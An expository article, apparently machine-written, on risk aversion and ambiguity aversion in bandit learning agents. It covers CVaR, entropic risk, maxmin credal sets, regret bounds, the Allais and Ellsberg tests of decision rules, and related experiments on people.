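# Risk aversion over outcomes and ambiguity aversion over hypotheses in learning agents

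## The three layers of uncertainty a learning agent faces

Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion are two kinds of caution in choices with uncertain results. A risk-averse agent gives up some average reward to avoid bad outcomes, even when it knows every probability exactly. An ambiguity-averse agent gives up average reward because it does not know the probabilities and does not trust any single estimate of them enough to act on it. Both are traits of people in economics, but in machine learning they are design decisions. Someone replaces the average in an algorithm's objective with a more pessimistic quantity, which the algorithm then has to maximize while it learns about its environment.

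Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for measurable uncertainty, where people know the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. A learning agent needs a finer division because it starts out not knowing the probabilities and then learns some of them. Some of its ignorance is temporary and some may be permanent, and a formula for caution that suits one kind can be badly wrong for the other.

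### The bandit problem

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest setting in which an agent learns by acting. On each round, the agent picks one action, called an arm, from a fixed list and receives a reward. It sees only that arm's reward, so it has to try arms that may be poor to find out whether they are.

Call a single probability distribution over the outcomes of an arm a *law*. In the stochastic version of the problem, each arm has one law, the law stays the same for ever, and every reward is an independent draw from it. The agent does not know the laws at the start. The usual yardstick for its performance is expected regret, which Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, writes for N rounds as

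expected regret = N × (expected reward of the best arm) − (total reward the agent expects to earn).

An agent that knew all the laws would play the best arm every time and have zero regret. A learner cannot achieve this, but its regret can grow more slowly than N, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

UCB (upper confidence bound) is a standard algorithm that achieves this. For each arm, it adds a bonus of 2√(ln N / t) to the average reward so far, where t is the number of times it has played that arm. Then it plays the arm with the highest sum. The bonus deliberately makes the estimate optimistic. If the optimism is correct, the agent is playing a good arm. If it is mistaken, each play shrinks the bonus, and after enough plays the arm no longer has the highest sum. With K arms and rewards between −1 and +1, the expected regret of UCB is at most 8√(KN ln N) + 3K, whatever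 the laws are. For two arms, this bound is about 0.34 per round over ten thousand rounds and 0.042 per round over a million. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because for every algorithm there are laws that force a regret of at least √(KN)/10.

All of this assumes that the laws never change. Adversarial bandits drop that assumption and let an arm's expected reward depend in any way on the whole history of play. No agent can keep up with an arbitrary sequence, so regret now compares the agent with the best single arm it could have played throughout, given the rewards on offer in each round. With finitely many arms, the achievable regret is still of order √(KN), as Kosoy notes, but with very many or infinitely many arms, the theory again has to assume that rewards depend on the arm in some regular way.

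Many real environments sit between these two extremes. Some of their features hold still and others do not.

### Outcome, law and hypothesis

Kosoy gives a small example of such an environment. A program controls the traffic lights of a town with three roads. One road runs from a residential district to the beach, another from the same district to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Every day the program sets how long each light stays red or green at the two crossings, and its reward is minus the total time drivers spend waiting. The expected number of trips on the crossing road is a constant that the program does not know. The residents also want a constant amount of leisure, so the expected combined number of trips to the beach and the cinema is a second unknown constant. The split between beach and cinema varies with the weather and the films showing that week, and may also depend on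 the settings of the lights.

There are three separate things here that the program does not know.

- **The outcome, given the law.** Even with exact probabilities for today's traffic, the actual number of cars is a matter of chance. This is *outcome risk*.
- **The law, given the hypothesis.** Suppose the program knew both constants. Many laws would still agree with them, from all the leisure traffic going to the beach to all of it going to the cinema, and today's law could be any of these. When the agent attaches no single probability to the candidates, its uncertainty about the law is *ambiguity*.
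- **The hypothesis.** The program does not know the two constants, so it does not know which description of the town is true.

A *hypothesis* here is a candidate description of the environment. A precise hypothesis assigns one law to each arm, which leaves the middle layer empty and gives the stochastic bandit. An imprecise hypothesis assigns each arm a set of permitted laws. "Nature" is the usual name for whatever chooses a law from the set, and the choice may differ from round to round. The word covers anything the designer could not model, which need not be an opponent with aims. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) let nature's choice depend on the entire history, including the agent's own actions. One of their motivating cases is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the people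 around it may change their behaviour in response to what it did last week.

The third layer is normally the one the agent learns. The true hypothesis stays fixed while data arrive, so each observation is evidence about it, and the agent gradually rules out hypotheses that fit badly. Data don't resolve the middle layer in this way. Even if everyone went to the beach for a month, they might or might not go tomorrow, as long as the hypothesis allows for either.

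The designer decides where to draw the line between those two layers, and that decision is closer to a bet about the facts than a matter of taste.

For the traffic problem, Kosoy advises starting from a model with unknown parameters, treating those that hardly change over time as the hypothesis, and leaving those that can change unpredictably to nature. An agent that tries to learn an unstable parameter will trust an average that may stop holding tomorrow. Leaving a stable parameter to nature is also a mistake, because the agent will keep guarding against cases that a few hundred observations could have ruled out.

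### Formulas for caution

Two of the commonly used formulas apply only to the outcome layer. Each is a *risk measure*, a rule that maps the probability distribution of a reward to a single number. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, L.A. and Jagannathan, 2022) motivates these measures with clinical trials and financial portfolios, where the average is not enough to judge a drug or an investment because it does not show the losses in adverse events.

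Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average reward over the worst fraction α of cases. For a reward X,

CVaR_α(X) = max over ξ of { ξ − (1/α) E[(ξ − X)⁺] },

where (y)⁺ means y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. The best ξ is the reward that marks off the worst fraction α, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below that mark. At α = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean, and as α falls towards 0 it approaches the worst possible reward.

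Entropic risk with parameter β > 0 works on the whole distribution instead of cutting off a tail:

Ent_β(X) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)].

The exponential gives low rewards extra weight, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of reward. This gives the certainty equivalent, the sure payment that an agent with utility −exp(−βx) values as much as the gamble. The certainty equivalent is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance for small β, and approaches the worst outcome for very large β.

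Sign conventions vary in this literature and are easy to confuse. Here X is a reward, so the bad tail is the lower one. In many papers X is a loss, so the bad tail is the upper one. Tan and colleagues define CVaR by the upper tail and use α for the confidence level, so their formula has an infimum in place of the maximum and 1/(1 − α) in place of 1/α. Applying their formula to −X at level 1 − α and changing the sign of the result gives the CVaR used here. An agent with α = 0.95 is therefore nearly indifferent to risk under our convention, but considers only the worst 5% of cases under theirs.

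The other formula concerns the law. A *credal set* C is a closed convex set of laws, all of which the agent treats as possible. Convexity means that if two laws are in the set, every mixture of them is too. The requirement costs nothing under a worst-case rule, because, as Kosoy points out, filling in the mixtures and limit points of a set leaves the lowest expectation over it unchanged. The rule itself is maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived in 1989 from conditions on an agent's preferences. It gives an action f the value

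V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

and recommends the action with the highest value. The function u is the utility of an outcome; in what follows u is simply the reward. With only one law in C, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. With more than one, it accommodates choices that no single probability can explain, among them the well-known preference for betting on an urn of known composition, as Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, shows.

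### Two arms and one choice

Suppose a bandit has two arms. Arm S always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm R gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Arm R's expected reward is 0.6, so an agent that maximizes expected reward plays R.

An agent that uses CVaR at level 0.5 values R at its average over the worst half of cases. That half consists of the 40% in which R pays nothing and a further 10% in which it pays 1, so the average is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Under entropic risk with β = 1, R is worth −ln(0.4 + 0.6e⁻¹), or about 0.477. For a maxmin agent, R is worth its lowest expected reward, which is 0.4 if the probability of a payment could lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Arm S is worth 0.5 under every criterion because its reward doesn't vary and its distribution is known.

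| Rule | Value of S | Value of R | Choice | The choice becomes R when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.5 | 0.6 | R | (already R) |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | S | α is above 0.8 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 0.5 | 0.477 | S | β is below about 0.81 |
| Maxmin, mean of R in [0.4, 0.8] | 0.5 | 0.4 | S | the lower end is above 0.5 |

All three cautious agents play S, so someone who watched only their choices could not tell them apart. The last column partly shows how they differ. To move either of the first two to R, the designer has to change the agent's tolerance for bad outcomes. The maxmin agent can switch when its set of laws changes, even if its attitude to outcomes stays the same. If the designer tells all three that the probability of a payment is exactly 0.6, the maxmin agent's set shrinks to one law, its value for R rises to 0.6, and it switches to R. The other two had already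 assumed 0.6, so they keep playing S.

### What a designer has to settle

Anyone who specifies such an agent, or reads a guarantee for one, first needs to know what the caution is about, and a formula with a minimum over laws leaves this open. The interval [0.4, 0.8] might mean that R's law actually moves within those limits, that the law is fixed but the agent has yet to learn it, or that the evidence supports a narrower interval, which the designer widened to make the agent more careful. Hill describes the last possibility as a general difficulty with maxmin. When two agents have the same utility function, the more uncertainty-averse one is the one whose set contains the other's, so the set reflects attitude as well as belief. Treating the set as purely a record of the evidence also causes a problem, because an agent that knows nothing about R would have to use the interval [0, 1] and value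 R at 0, below an arm that it knows to yield 1 in one round out of a hundred.

These readings lead to different choices once the agent collects data. Suppose that R's law is fixed and the agent plays R 185 times, with an average reward of 0.6. A standard 95% confidence interval (from Hoeffding's inequality) then has its lower end just above 0.5. An agent that takes the worst case over that interval switches to R, because the data has removed the ambiguity, which was ignorance of the hypothesis. If R's law can instead change every round within [0.4, 0.8], the same 185 rewards are evidence only about those rounds. The worst case for the next round is still 0.4, so a maxmin agent should still choose S. The CVaR agent also stays with S after seeing the same data, but for an unrelated reason. It is now surer than before that R pays nothing in 40% of rounds.

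In the fixed-law case, an agent that starts with the interval [0.4, 0.8] for R's mean and plays by the worst case chooses S in the first round. Arm S yields no information about R, so the interval never shrinks and the agent plays S forever, even if R's true mean is 0.8. UCB avoids this because it is optimistic about what it can still learn. Pessimism is appropriate for the part of the environment that observation cannot pin down. If an agent also applies it to the hypothesis layer, it may never gather the data that would resolve its uncertainty.

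The interval may also be hard for an agent to learn when its ends are unknown. Kosoy warns that bandits in which each hypothesis only sets a bound on an arm's expected reward often have poor regret bounds. The interval for R is useful for showing how to value an arm, but hypotheses of this form may not make a good class to learn from.

The regret bound must also match the agent's decision criterion. Suppose that R's law is fixed at 0.6. An agent that always plays S then has an expected regret of 0.1 per round, or 100,000 over a million rounds. UCB does far better. Kosoy's second bound for it is 16K ln N / g + 3K, where g is the gap between the best arm and the next best, and for these two arms it comes to about 1,100 after rescaling the rewards. But an agent can only keep its expected regret that low by playing R in roughly 99% of rounds, and R is the wrong arm by the CVaR criterion, worth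 0.2 against 0.5 for S. A tighter bound on expected regret therefore makes it more certain that the agent ignores the risk it was supposed to avoid. A guarantee for a CVaR agent has to compare the CVaR of the arms, and a guarantee for a maxmin agent has to compare its earnings with the reward it could have secured against every law the true hypothesis permits. Agents with regret of order √N under these three comparisons can end up playing different arms.

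## Testing a decision rule with the Allais and Ellsberg choices

A single choice between a safe arm and a risky one, as in the two-arm example, can't separate caution about outcomes from caution about laws, but two older problems can. The French economist Maurice Allais published one in 1953 and the American analyst Daniel Ellsberg published the other in 1961, both as objections to expected utility theory. Each problem consists of two choices, and the objection depends on the combination of answers. A designer can apply a decision rule to the same choices to see which kind of uncertainty it is cautious about. Showing the Allais or Ellsberg pattern doesn't by itself make a rule good or bad.

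### The Allais choices

The first choice is between gambles 1A and 1B, the second between 2A and 2B.

| Gamble | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 100% | 0 | $1.00 million |
| 1B | 1% | 89% | 10% | $1.39 million |
| 2A | 89% | 11% | 0 | $0.11 million |
| 2B | 90% | 0 | 10% | $0.50 million |

The common pattern is 1A in the first choice and 2B in the second. No utility function u allows both. Under expected utility, a preference for 1A means that u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(5), which simplifies to

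0.11 u(1) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(5).

A preference for 2B gives the same inequality with the sign reversed.

The Allais choices violate the independence axiom. If an agent prefers lottery L to lottery M, independence requires it to prefer an 11% chance of L to an 11% chance of M when the other 89% pays the same in both gambles. Let L be a certain $1 million and M a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If the other 89% pays $1 million, the two gambles are 1A and 1B. If it pays nothing, they are 2A and 2B. An agent that satisfies independence must choose both A gambles or both B gambles, unless it is indifferent.

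If reward is linear in money, an agent using CVaR at 5% values gamble 1A at $1 million. The worst 5% of cases for 1B consist of the 1% that pay nothing and 4% that pay $1 million, so the agent values 1B at (0.04/0.05) × $1 million = $0.8 million and takes 1A. In the second choice, both gambles pay nothing throughout their worst 5%, so the agent values both at zero and is indifferent. CVaR therefore reproduces the first choice in the Allais pattern but not the second.

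No level α makes the agent choose 1A and strictly prefer 2B. For every α up to 89%, 2A and 2B are tied at zero. Between 89% and 90.25% the agent chooses 1A and 2A, and above 90.25% it chooses 1B and 2B. When 2A and 2B are tied, an implementation that breaks ties by expected reward will pick 2B and appear to show the full Allais pattern, while one that takes the first item on the list will pick 2A.

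Some published objectives mix the mean with a tail measure, and such a mixture can give the full pattern. With the value 0.3 × mean + 0.7 × CVaR at 5%, gamble 1B is worth 0.3 × 1.39 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.977 million, just below the sure million. In the second pair, the CVaR terms are zero, so each gamble is worth 0.3 times its mean, which is 0.033 million for 2A and 0.15 million for 2B. Any weight on the mean above zero and below about 0.34 gives the same pattern.

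Entropic risk never produces the Allais pattern, because it is the certainty equivalent for an exponential utility and so ranks lotteries exactly as expected utility does. With β = 1 per million dollars, the agent picks 1B and 2B, and with β = 3 it picks 1A and 2A. Both choices switch at the same value, about 2.4. An entropic agent can be arbitrarily risk-averse and still satisfy independence, so the Allais pattern is distinct from risk aversion. The pattern tests whether an agent's caution about known odds depends on the rest of the lottery.

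### The Ellsberg choices

Ellsberg's best-known problem has two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the proportion in the other is unknown. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer to bet on the urn with the known proportion.

No single probability fits these preferences. Preferring the known urn for red implies that red has a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same of black, so the two probabilities would add up to less than one. The size of the prize and the shape of the utility function make no difference, since every bet has the same two payoffs.

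These choices violate the sure-thing principle, an axiom of Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences. The principle allows a preference between two bets to depend only on the cases in which they pay differently. The table lists the four possible results of drawing one ball from each urn.

| Bet | Both red | Known red, unknown black | Known black, unknown red | Both black |
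|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, known urn | $100 | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, unknown urn | $100 | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Black, unknown urn | 0 | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Black, known urn | 0 | 0 | $100 | $100 |

The first two bets both pay $100 if both balls are red and nothing if both are black. Swapping these two payments turns the first bet into the third and the second into the fourth. Under Savage's postulate P2, an agent that prefers the first bet to the second must prefer the third to the fourth, but people commonly prefer the fourth. The TIAA Institute's *Decision making under uncertainty* (2019) lists P2 and P4 as the postulates that Ellsberg choices can violate, but the swap in the table needs only P2.

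Ellsberg's other version uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Their preference reverses when yellow is added to both bets, although it should not. This version is convenient for testing software because one set of probability laws covers all four bets. If black can have any probability from 0 to 2/3, a maxmin agent values bets on red and black at $33.33 and $0, and bets on "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" at $66.67 and $33.33, which matches the common preferences.

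The Allais choices also break the sure-thing principle if we number the lottery tickets and treat each ticket as a case. But an agent who makes them can still assign a single probability to each event, unlike an agent who makes the Ellsberg choices.

CVaR needs a single probability distribution over rewards, so to test it on the two urns we have to give the agent a prior over the contents of the unknown urn. Suppose that prior is even between red and black. Each bet on the unknown urn then pays $100 with probability one half, as on the known urn. CVaR at 80% averages over the half of cases that pay nothing and a further 30% that pay $100, so it values a bet on either urn at 30/0.8 = $37.50. Any other law-invariant rule, meaning one that depends only on the overall distribution of the reward, also values the two urns equally. A lopsided prior doesn't produce the Ellsberg choices either, since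 it makes the unknown urn more attractive than the known one for one of the colours.

A maxmin agent whose set includes every probability of red in [0.3, 0.7] values either bet on the unknown urn at $30 and either bet on the known urn at $50, so it shows the Ellsberg pattern. The smooth ambiguity model can also produce this pattern by averaging a concave function of the expected utilities.

### The results side by side

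The Allais values in the table are in millions of dollars, and the Ellsberg values are in dollars. All rules except maxmin use an even prior for the unknown urn.

| Rule | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | Allais pattern | Known urn | Unknown urn | Ellsberg pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1.39 | 0.11 | 0.50 | No | 50 | 50 | No |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | Half | 0 | 0 | No |
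| CVaR, α = 80% | 1 | 0.988 | 0 | 0 | Half | 37.50 | 37.50 | No |
| 0.3 mean + 0.7 CVaR at 5% | 1 | 0.977 | 0.033 | 0.15 | Yes | 15 | 15 | No |
| Entropic, β = 1 per million | 1 | 1.084 | 0.072 | 0.105 | No | 50 | 50 | No |
| Entropic, β = 3 per million | 1 | 0.971 | 0.037 | 0.035 | No | 50 | 50 | No |
| Maxmin, red in [0.3, 0.7] | 1 | 1.39 | 0.11 | 0.50 | No | 50 | 30 | Yes |

In the last row, the Allais values equal the expected rewards. All laws in the credal set assign the same odds to a known lottery, so maxmin reduces to expected utility there. *Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) points out that this holds in Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, which includes objective lotteries. Versions of maxmin derived without objective lotteries make no prediction about them. A maxmin agent can therefore be extremely averse to ambiguity without ever showing the Allais pattern, and if it maximizes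 money, it isn't averse to risk.

Two features of an implementation can undermine this reading. The first is a credal set that still contains several laws after the agent has been told the odds. A designer who distrusts the announced odds may include laws that give 1B more than a 1% chance of paying nothing, and with enough distrust the maxmin agent chooses 1A and 2B. The second is randomization. If the agent may toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, it wins with probability one half whatever the unknown urn contains, provided that the contents don't depend on the coin. The worst-case expected payoff is then $50, so the preference for the known urn disappears. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, mention this hedge as a possible source of bias in experiments where people choose their own colour.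 A test of a program should offer one fixed bet per urn and state whether the program may randomize.

### Known odds in two stages

Applying a risk measure twice can also give the wrong answer. A program may first use the measure to value each possible composition of an urn, then apply it again to those values. This gives the same result as a single calculation for expected reward and for entropic risk with the same β in both steps, but not for CVaR.

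Halevy's experiment makes the difference visible with four urns of ten balls each. Urn 1 contains five red and five black balls. Urn 2 has an unknown composition. For urn 3, a draw from eleven tickets numbered 0 to 10 sets the number of red balls, with each number equally likely. Urn 4 is all red or all black with equal probability. Urns 3 and 4 are compound lotteries, which involve two random steps with known odds. Multiplying the probabilities shows that a bet on red wins half of the time. Economists call this calculation *reduction*.

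With a $100 prize and CVaR at 80%, an agent that reduces the two steps to a single lottery values urns 1, 3 and 4 at $37.50 each. An agent that applies CVaR at each step still values urns 1 and 4 at $37.50, because only one step is random in each. For urn 3, it first applies CVaR to each of the eleven possible compositions, which gives $0 for the three with at most two red balls, then $12.50, $25 and so on up to $100. It then averages the worst 80% of those eleven values, which gives urn 3 a value of about $28.13.

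If this agent has a uniform prior over the composition of urn 2, it also values urn 2 at $28.13 and prefers the known urn. It therefore shows the Ellsberg pattern with a single prior rather than a credal set. The cause is its failure to reduce compound lotteries, since it marks down urn 3 by the same amount even though urn 3's odds are fully known. A maxmin agent that reduces compound lotteries would value urn 3 like urn 1 and mark down only urn 2. An Ellsberg test therefore needs a compound urn to establish that an agent is cautious about unknown laws.

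### Do the patterns go together in people?

Halevy ran the same kind of test on people. At the University of British Columbia, 104 subjects bet on the four urns for a prize of 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and another 38 bet for a prize of 20 dollars. Subjects chose a colour for each urn and stated the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A computer then generated a random offer and bought the bet if the offer was above the stated price. In the 2-dollar group, the average prices were $1.06 for urn 1, $0.88 for the unknown urn, $0.93 for urn 3 and $0.95 for urn 4.

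The individual prices are more informative. Of the 23 people who set equal prices for urns 1, 3 and 4, 22 also set the same price for the unknown urn. If the two traits were unrelated, we would expect only four or five to do so. Halevy concluded that a theory describing ambiguity aversion in people should also explain why they fail to reduce compound lotteries.

Abdellaoui and colleagues repeated the comparison with 115 students in France and a €50 prize. Their urns held two balls each, and they added a third compound lottery that resembled the way they had filled the unknown urn. They expected this resemblance to strengthen the link, if anything, but the link was weaker.

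| Subjects who treated as equal to the known urn | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The compound urns and the unknown urn | 22 | 13 |
| The compound urns only | 1 | 4 |
| The unknown urn only | 6 | 17 |
| Neither | 113 | 81 |
| Total | 142 | 115 |

A standard maxmin agent belongs in the second row, but hardly anyone is in it. The third row differs most between the studies. More than half of the ambiguity-neutral subjects in France did not reduce, so a person can be neutral to ambiguity without reducing. All four people in the second row were advanced engineering students, out of eleven engineers who reduced. With only four people, this is weak evidence against the idea that people dislike the unknown urn only because they can't multiply probabilities.

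Both studies also counted subjects as indifferent only if their prices were exactly equal. An indifferent subject who sets prices a little carelessly ends up in the last row, so that row probably includes too many people. In Halevy's data, 17 people priced every bet at exactly half the prize. They may have calculated expected values or just picked a round number. The association remains when he excludes them.

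The remaining subjects in Halevy's sample departed from reduction in different ways. He assigned 58 to a pattern in which urns 1 and 4 have equal value and urn 3 differs, as with the two-step CVaR agent. He assigned another 58 to a pattern in which the value rises or falls steadily from urn 1 to urn 3 to urn 4. The even split is somewhat uncertain because the price rankings of 47 of these 116 people matched neither pattern exactly, so he assigned them to the closer one.

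*Ellsberg Re-revisited (2016)* tested both policy makers and students and found that attitudes to ambiguity are much more closely associated with attitudes to compound uncertainty when the second layer is subjective than when it has objective odds. Most subjects reduced objective compound lotteries when the probabilities were simple enough, which suggests that some of the failures to do so in the other experiments came from difficult arithmetic.

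None of this is evidence about the Allais pattern, since failing to reduce a compound lottery is a separate departure from expected utility. Dean and Ortoleva (2015), in *Is it All Connected?*, measured both the Allais and Ellsberg patterns in the same 190 people, recruited from Brown University. For the Allais pattern, they offered a sure amount x, either $4 or $8, against an 89% chance of x and a 10% chance of a larger prize z, and adjusted z until the subject was indifferent. They then found the prize y that made a 10% chance of y as good as an 11% chance of x. Expected utility implies that y = z, so the size of the Allais effect is (z − y)/x. It averaged 8.7%, with a median of zero. For ambiguity, the subjects valued bets on bags of 40 poker chips whose composition was known, unknown or randomly chosen. On average, they valued the unknown bag below the known one by 13.5% of expected value.

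The shortfall below expected value for the unknown bag correlated at 0.83 with the shortfall for the compound bag, but at only 0.16 with the Allais effect. Ordinary risk aversion lowers the value of both bags and also correlates with the Allais effect (at 0.26), so it could inflate both correlations. Holding risk aversion constant, using the reported correlations, reduces the 0.83 to about 0.78 and the 0.16 to about 0.05. Subjects who violated independence with known odds were more likely than others to violate it with unknown odds, but the sizes of the two violations were unrelated. Dean and Ortoleva regard this overlap as a problem for descriptive theories such as maxmin, which assume independence for known lotteries. The published version, *The empirical relationship between nonstandard economic behaviors* (Dean and Ortoleva, 2019), also reports a strong correlation between aversion to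 compound lotteries and aversion to ambiguity.

A weak correlation could also mean that the Allais effect is hard to measure. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 83 experiments from 30 studies and call the effect fragile. It tends to appear when payoffs are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, and under some designs it reverses. Dean and Ortoleva used small real payments, so their experiment was less likely to show it. Student samples are another limitation. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Econographics*, instead measured 21 behaviours in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and found a fairly simple structure in the correlations.

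Moreno and Rosokha (2016), in *Learning Under Compound Risk vs. Learning Under Ambiguity*, gave 113 students at Purdue University an urn of four marbles, of which one, two or three were black. About half of the students knew the random process that had filled the urn, and the others didn't. All the students watched twelve draws, in batches of three, and chose between bets and sure payments before and after each batch. The estimated initial beliefs were the same in both groups, but the students who knew the process then updated roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, while the others gave too much weight to each new batch. An urn test given only at the start would have shown no difference between the groups. The same could happen with a program, so the test is worth repeating after the agent has seen data.

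### From people's choices to an agent's objective

These experiments can refute a theory of how people choose, but they don't establish what an agent ought to maximize, since a pattern may be common because it is sensible or because people make the same mistake. They provide indirect evidence on that question by helping to explain why people choose as they do. If ambiguity aversion were only a failure to multiply known probabilities, there would be little point in building it into a machine that multiplies without error. Halevy's table makes this explanation plausible, but the French engineers' choices count against it. Abdellaoui and colleagues also cite a later study by Halevy in which 20% to 30% of subjects remained sensitive to ambiguity after being taught to reduce compound lotteries.

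The better arguments concern how a rule affects the agent that follows it. For example, a mixture rule that produces the Allais pattern can make the agent abandon its own plan when the lottery unfolds in two steps. With probability 89% the agent receives $1 million at once. Otherwise it has to choose between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Beforehand, planning to take the sure million is equivalent to 1A and planning to gamble is equivalent to 1B, so the agent prefers the first plan, which it values at $1 million against $0.977 million for the second. But if it then has to choose, the gamble has a mean of $4.55 million and a CVaR of zero, which makes it worth $1.36 million, and the agent takes it. The agent foresees this and would pay up to $23,000 in advance to have the option to gamble removed. An expected utility maximizer, including the entropic agent, has no such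 conflict here. Learning agents constantly face sequences of choices, so this conflict counts against the mixture rule however many people share the Allais pattern. A designer may still accept it, for instance if the agent can commit to a plan.

For the Ellsberg pattern, the dispute is whether a rational agent needs a single prior. Savage's axioms imply that it should act as if it had one. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, reply that the axioms don't determine which prior to use. They describe a 70-year-old smoker who enters his medical data into five online calculators and gets a ten-year risk of heart disease between 25% and 53%. He could satisfy the axioms by picking a number in that range, but an important decision would then depend on an arbitrary choice. This objection seems right for an agent that has to decide on the evidence at hand. It is weaker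 when the probability law is fixed and easy to observe, because the data will soon override a poor choice of prior.

People's choices matter directly when an agent acts on someone's behalf, as an automated investment adviser does. The designer then wants to know how much that client would give up to avoid unknown odds, and asking the client is better than relying on averages from students betting on coloured balls. The TIAA Institute paper gives a similar reason for doubting that results from such artificial bets carry over to economic decisions. On reflection, the client may also want to correct some of the choices that a test records. For example, a client who sees that urns 1 and 3 give the same odds may ask the adviser to treat them alike but still avoid urn 2.

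## Choosing a risk measure and reading the regret bound of a risk-averse bandit

A designer who wants an agent to be cautious about known odds must choose a risk measure. Most work on risk-averse bandits uses CVaR, entropic risk or mean-variance, which is the mean reward minus a fixed multiple of the reward's variance. These measures can rank the same arms differently, and some rankings take far more data to learn than others.

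### What each measure responds to

CVaR depends only on the worst fraction α of cases. In *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*, Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018) suggest it for medical trials because, in an average, a drug's high success rate can outweigh the deaths it causes. The drawback is that the agent is indifferent between arms that differ only in their better cases, as it was between gambles 2A and 2B.

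A worse fault of mean-variance is that it penalizes good surprises as well as bad ones, so the agent can turn down an arm that is never worse than the one it picks. Suppose one arm always pays 1, and another pays 1 in 90% of rounds and 3 in the rest. The second arm has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.36, so an agent that subtracts the full variance values it at 0.84 and picks the first arm. CVaR and entropic risk never rank the first arm above the second, because raising a reward can't lower either measure. The fault doesn't matter if rewards are normally distributed, because entropic risk then exactly equals the mean minus β/2 times the variance.

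Changing the unit of reward can change how some risk measures rank arms. CVaR's ranking stays the same, because making all rewards ten times as large makes every CVaR ten times as large. But β is expressed per unit of reward, and so is the multiple in mean-variance. Of the two earlier arms, S always pays 0.5 and R has a 60% chance of paying 1. An entropic agent with β = 0.5 values R at 0.539 and plays it. If an engineer starts recording the same rewards in tenths, so that S pays 5 and R pays 10, without changing β, the agent values R at 1.81 and switches to S.

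The measures also differ in how risk builds up over time. The table gives the value of R per round when the agent applies each measure to the total reward of several independent rounds.

| Rounds in the total | CVaR, α = 0.5 | Entropic, β = 1 | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.477 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.477 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.477 | 0.48 |

Entropic risk and mean-variance add up over independent rounds, so the agent's preference is the same over one round or a hundred. With CVaR, the preference can change. An agent that applies CVaR to each round prefers S, but one that applies it to the total of a hundred rounds prefers R, because good rounds offset most of the bad ones. The designer should apply CVaR to each round if the rounds are different patients, since one patient's recovery doesn't make up for another's death, and to the total if the rounds are days of trading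 for the same client.

In problems with several steps, this additivity lets an entropic agent plan backwards from the last step. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) credits Marthe and colleagues with showing that, among utility-based measures, only the entropic family has this property. With discounting, the agent can apply the measure to the discounted total or to the remaining value at every step, and the results differ. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) points out that the first version can let an agent enter dangerous states as long as the risk of the whole run is acceptable, and that the agent's best plan may change partway through. The second version avoids both problems but may be too cautious.

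CVaR seems the better default when each bad round is a harm in itself. Entropic risk suits an agent that cares about its total reward, provided that β times the range of rewards is small, because the amount of data needed grows exponentially with that product.

### Risk regret

Write ρ(a) for the value that the chosen measure gives to the law of arm a. Over N rounds,

risk regret = sum over arms a of [ρ(best arm) − ρ(a)] × (expected number of plays of a).

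The term "risk regret" comes from *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits* (Chang, Zhu and Tan, 2020), which uses it when no arm meets a preset limit on CVaR and the agent has to find the least risky one. Under CVaR at 0.5, S is worth 0.5 and R only 0.2, so each play of R adds 0.3 to the risk regret. Ordinary UCB plays R almost all the time, so its risk regret is close to 300,000 over a million rounds.

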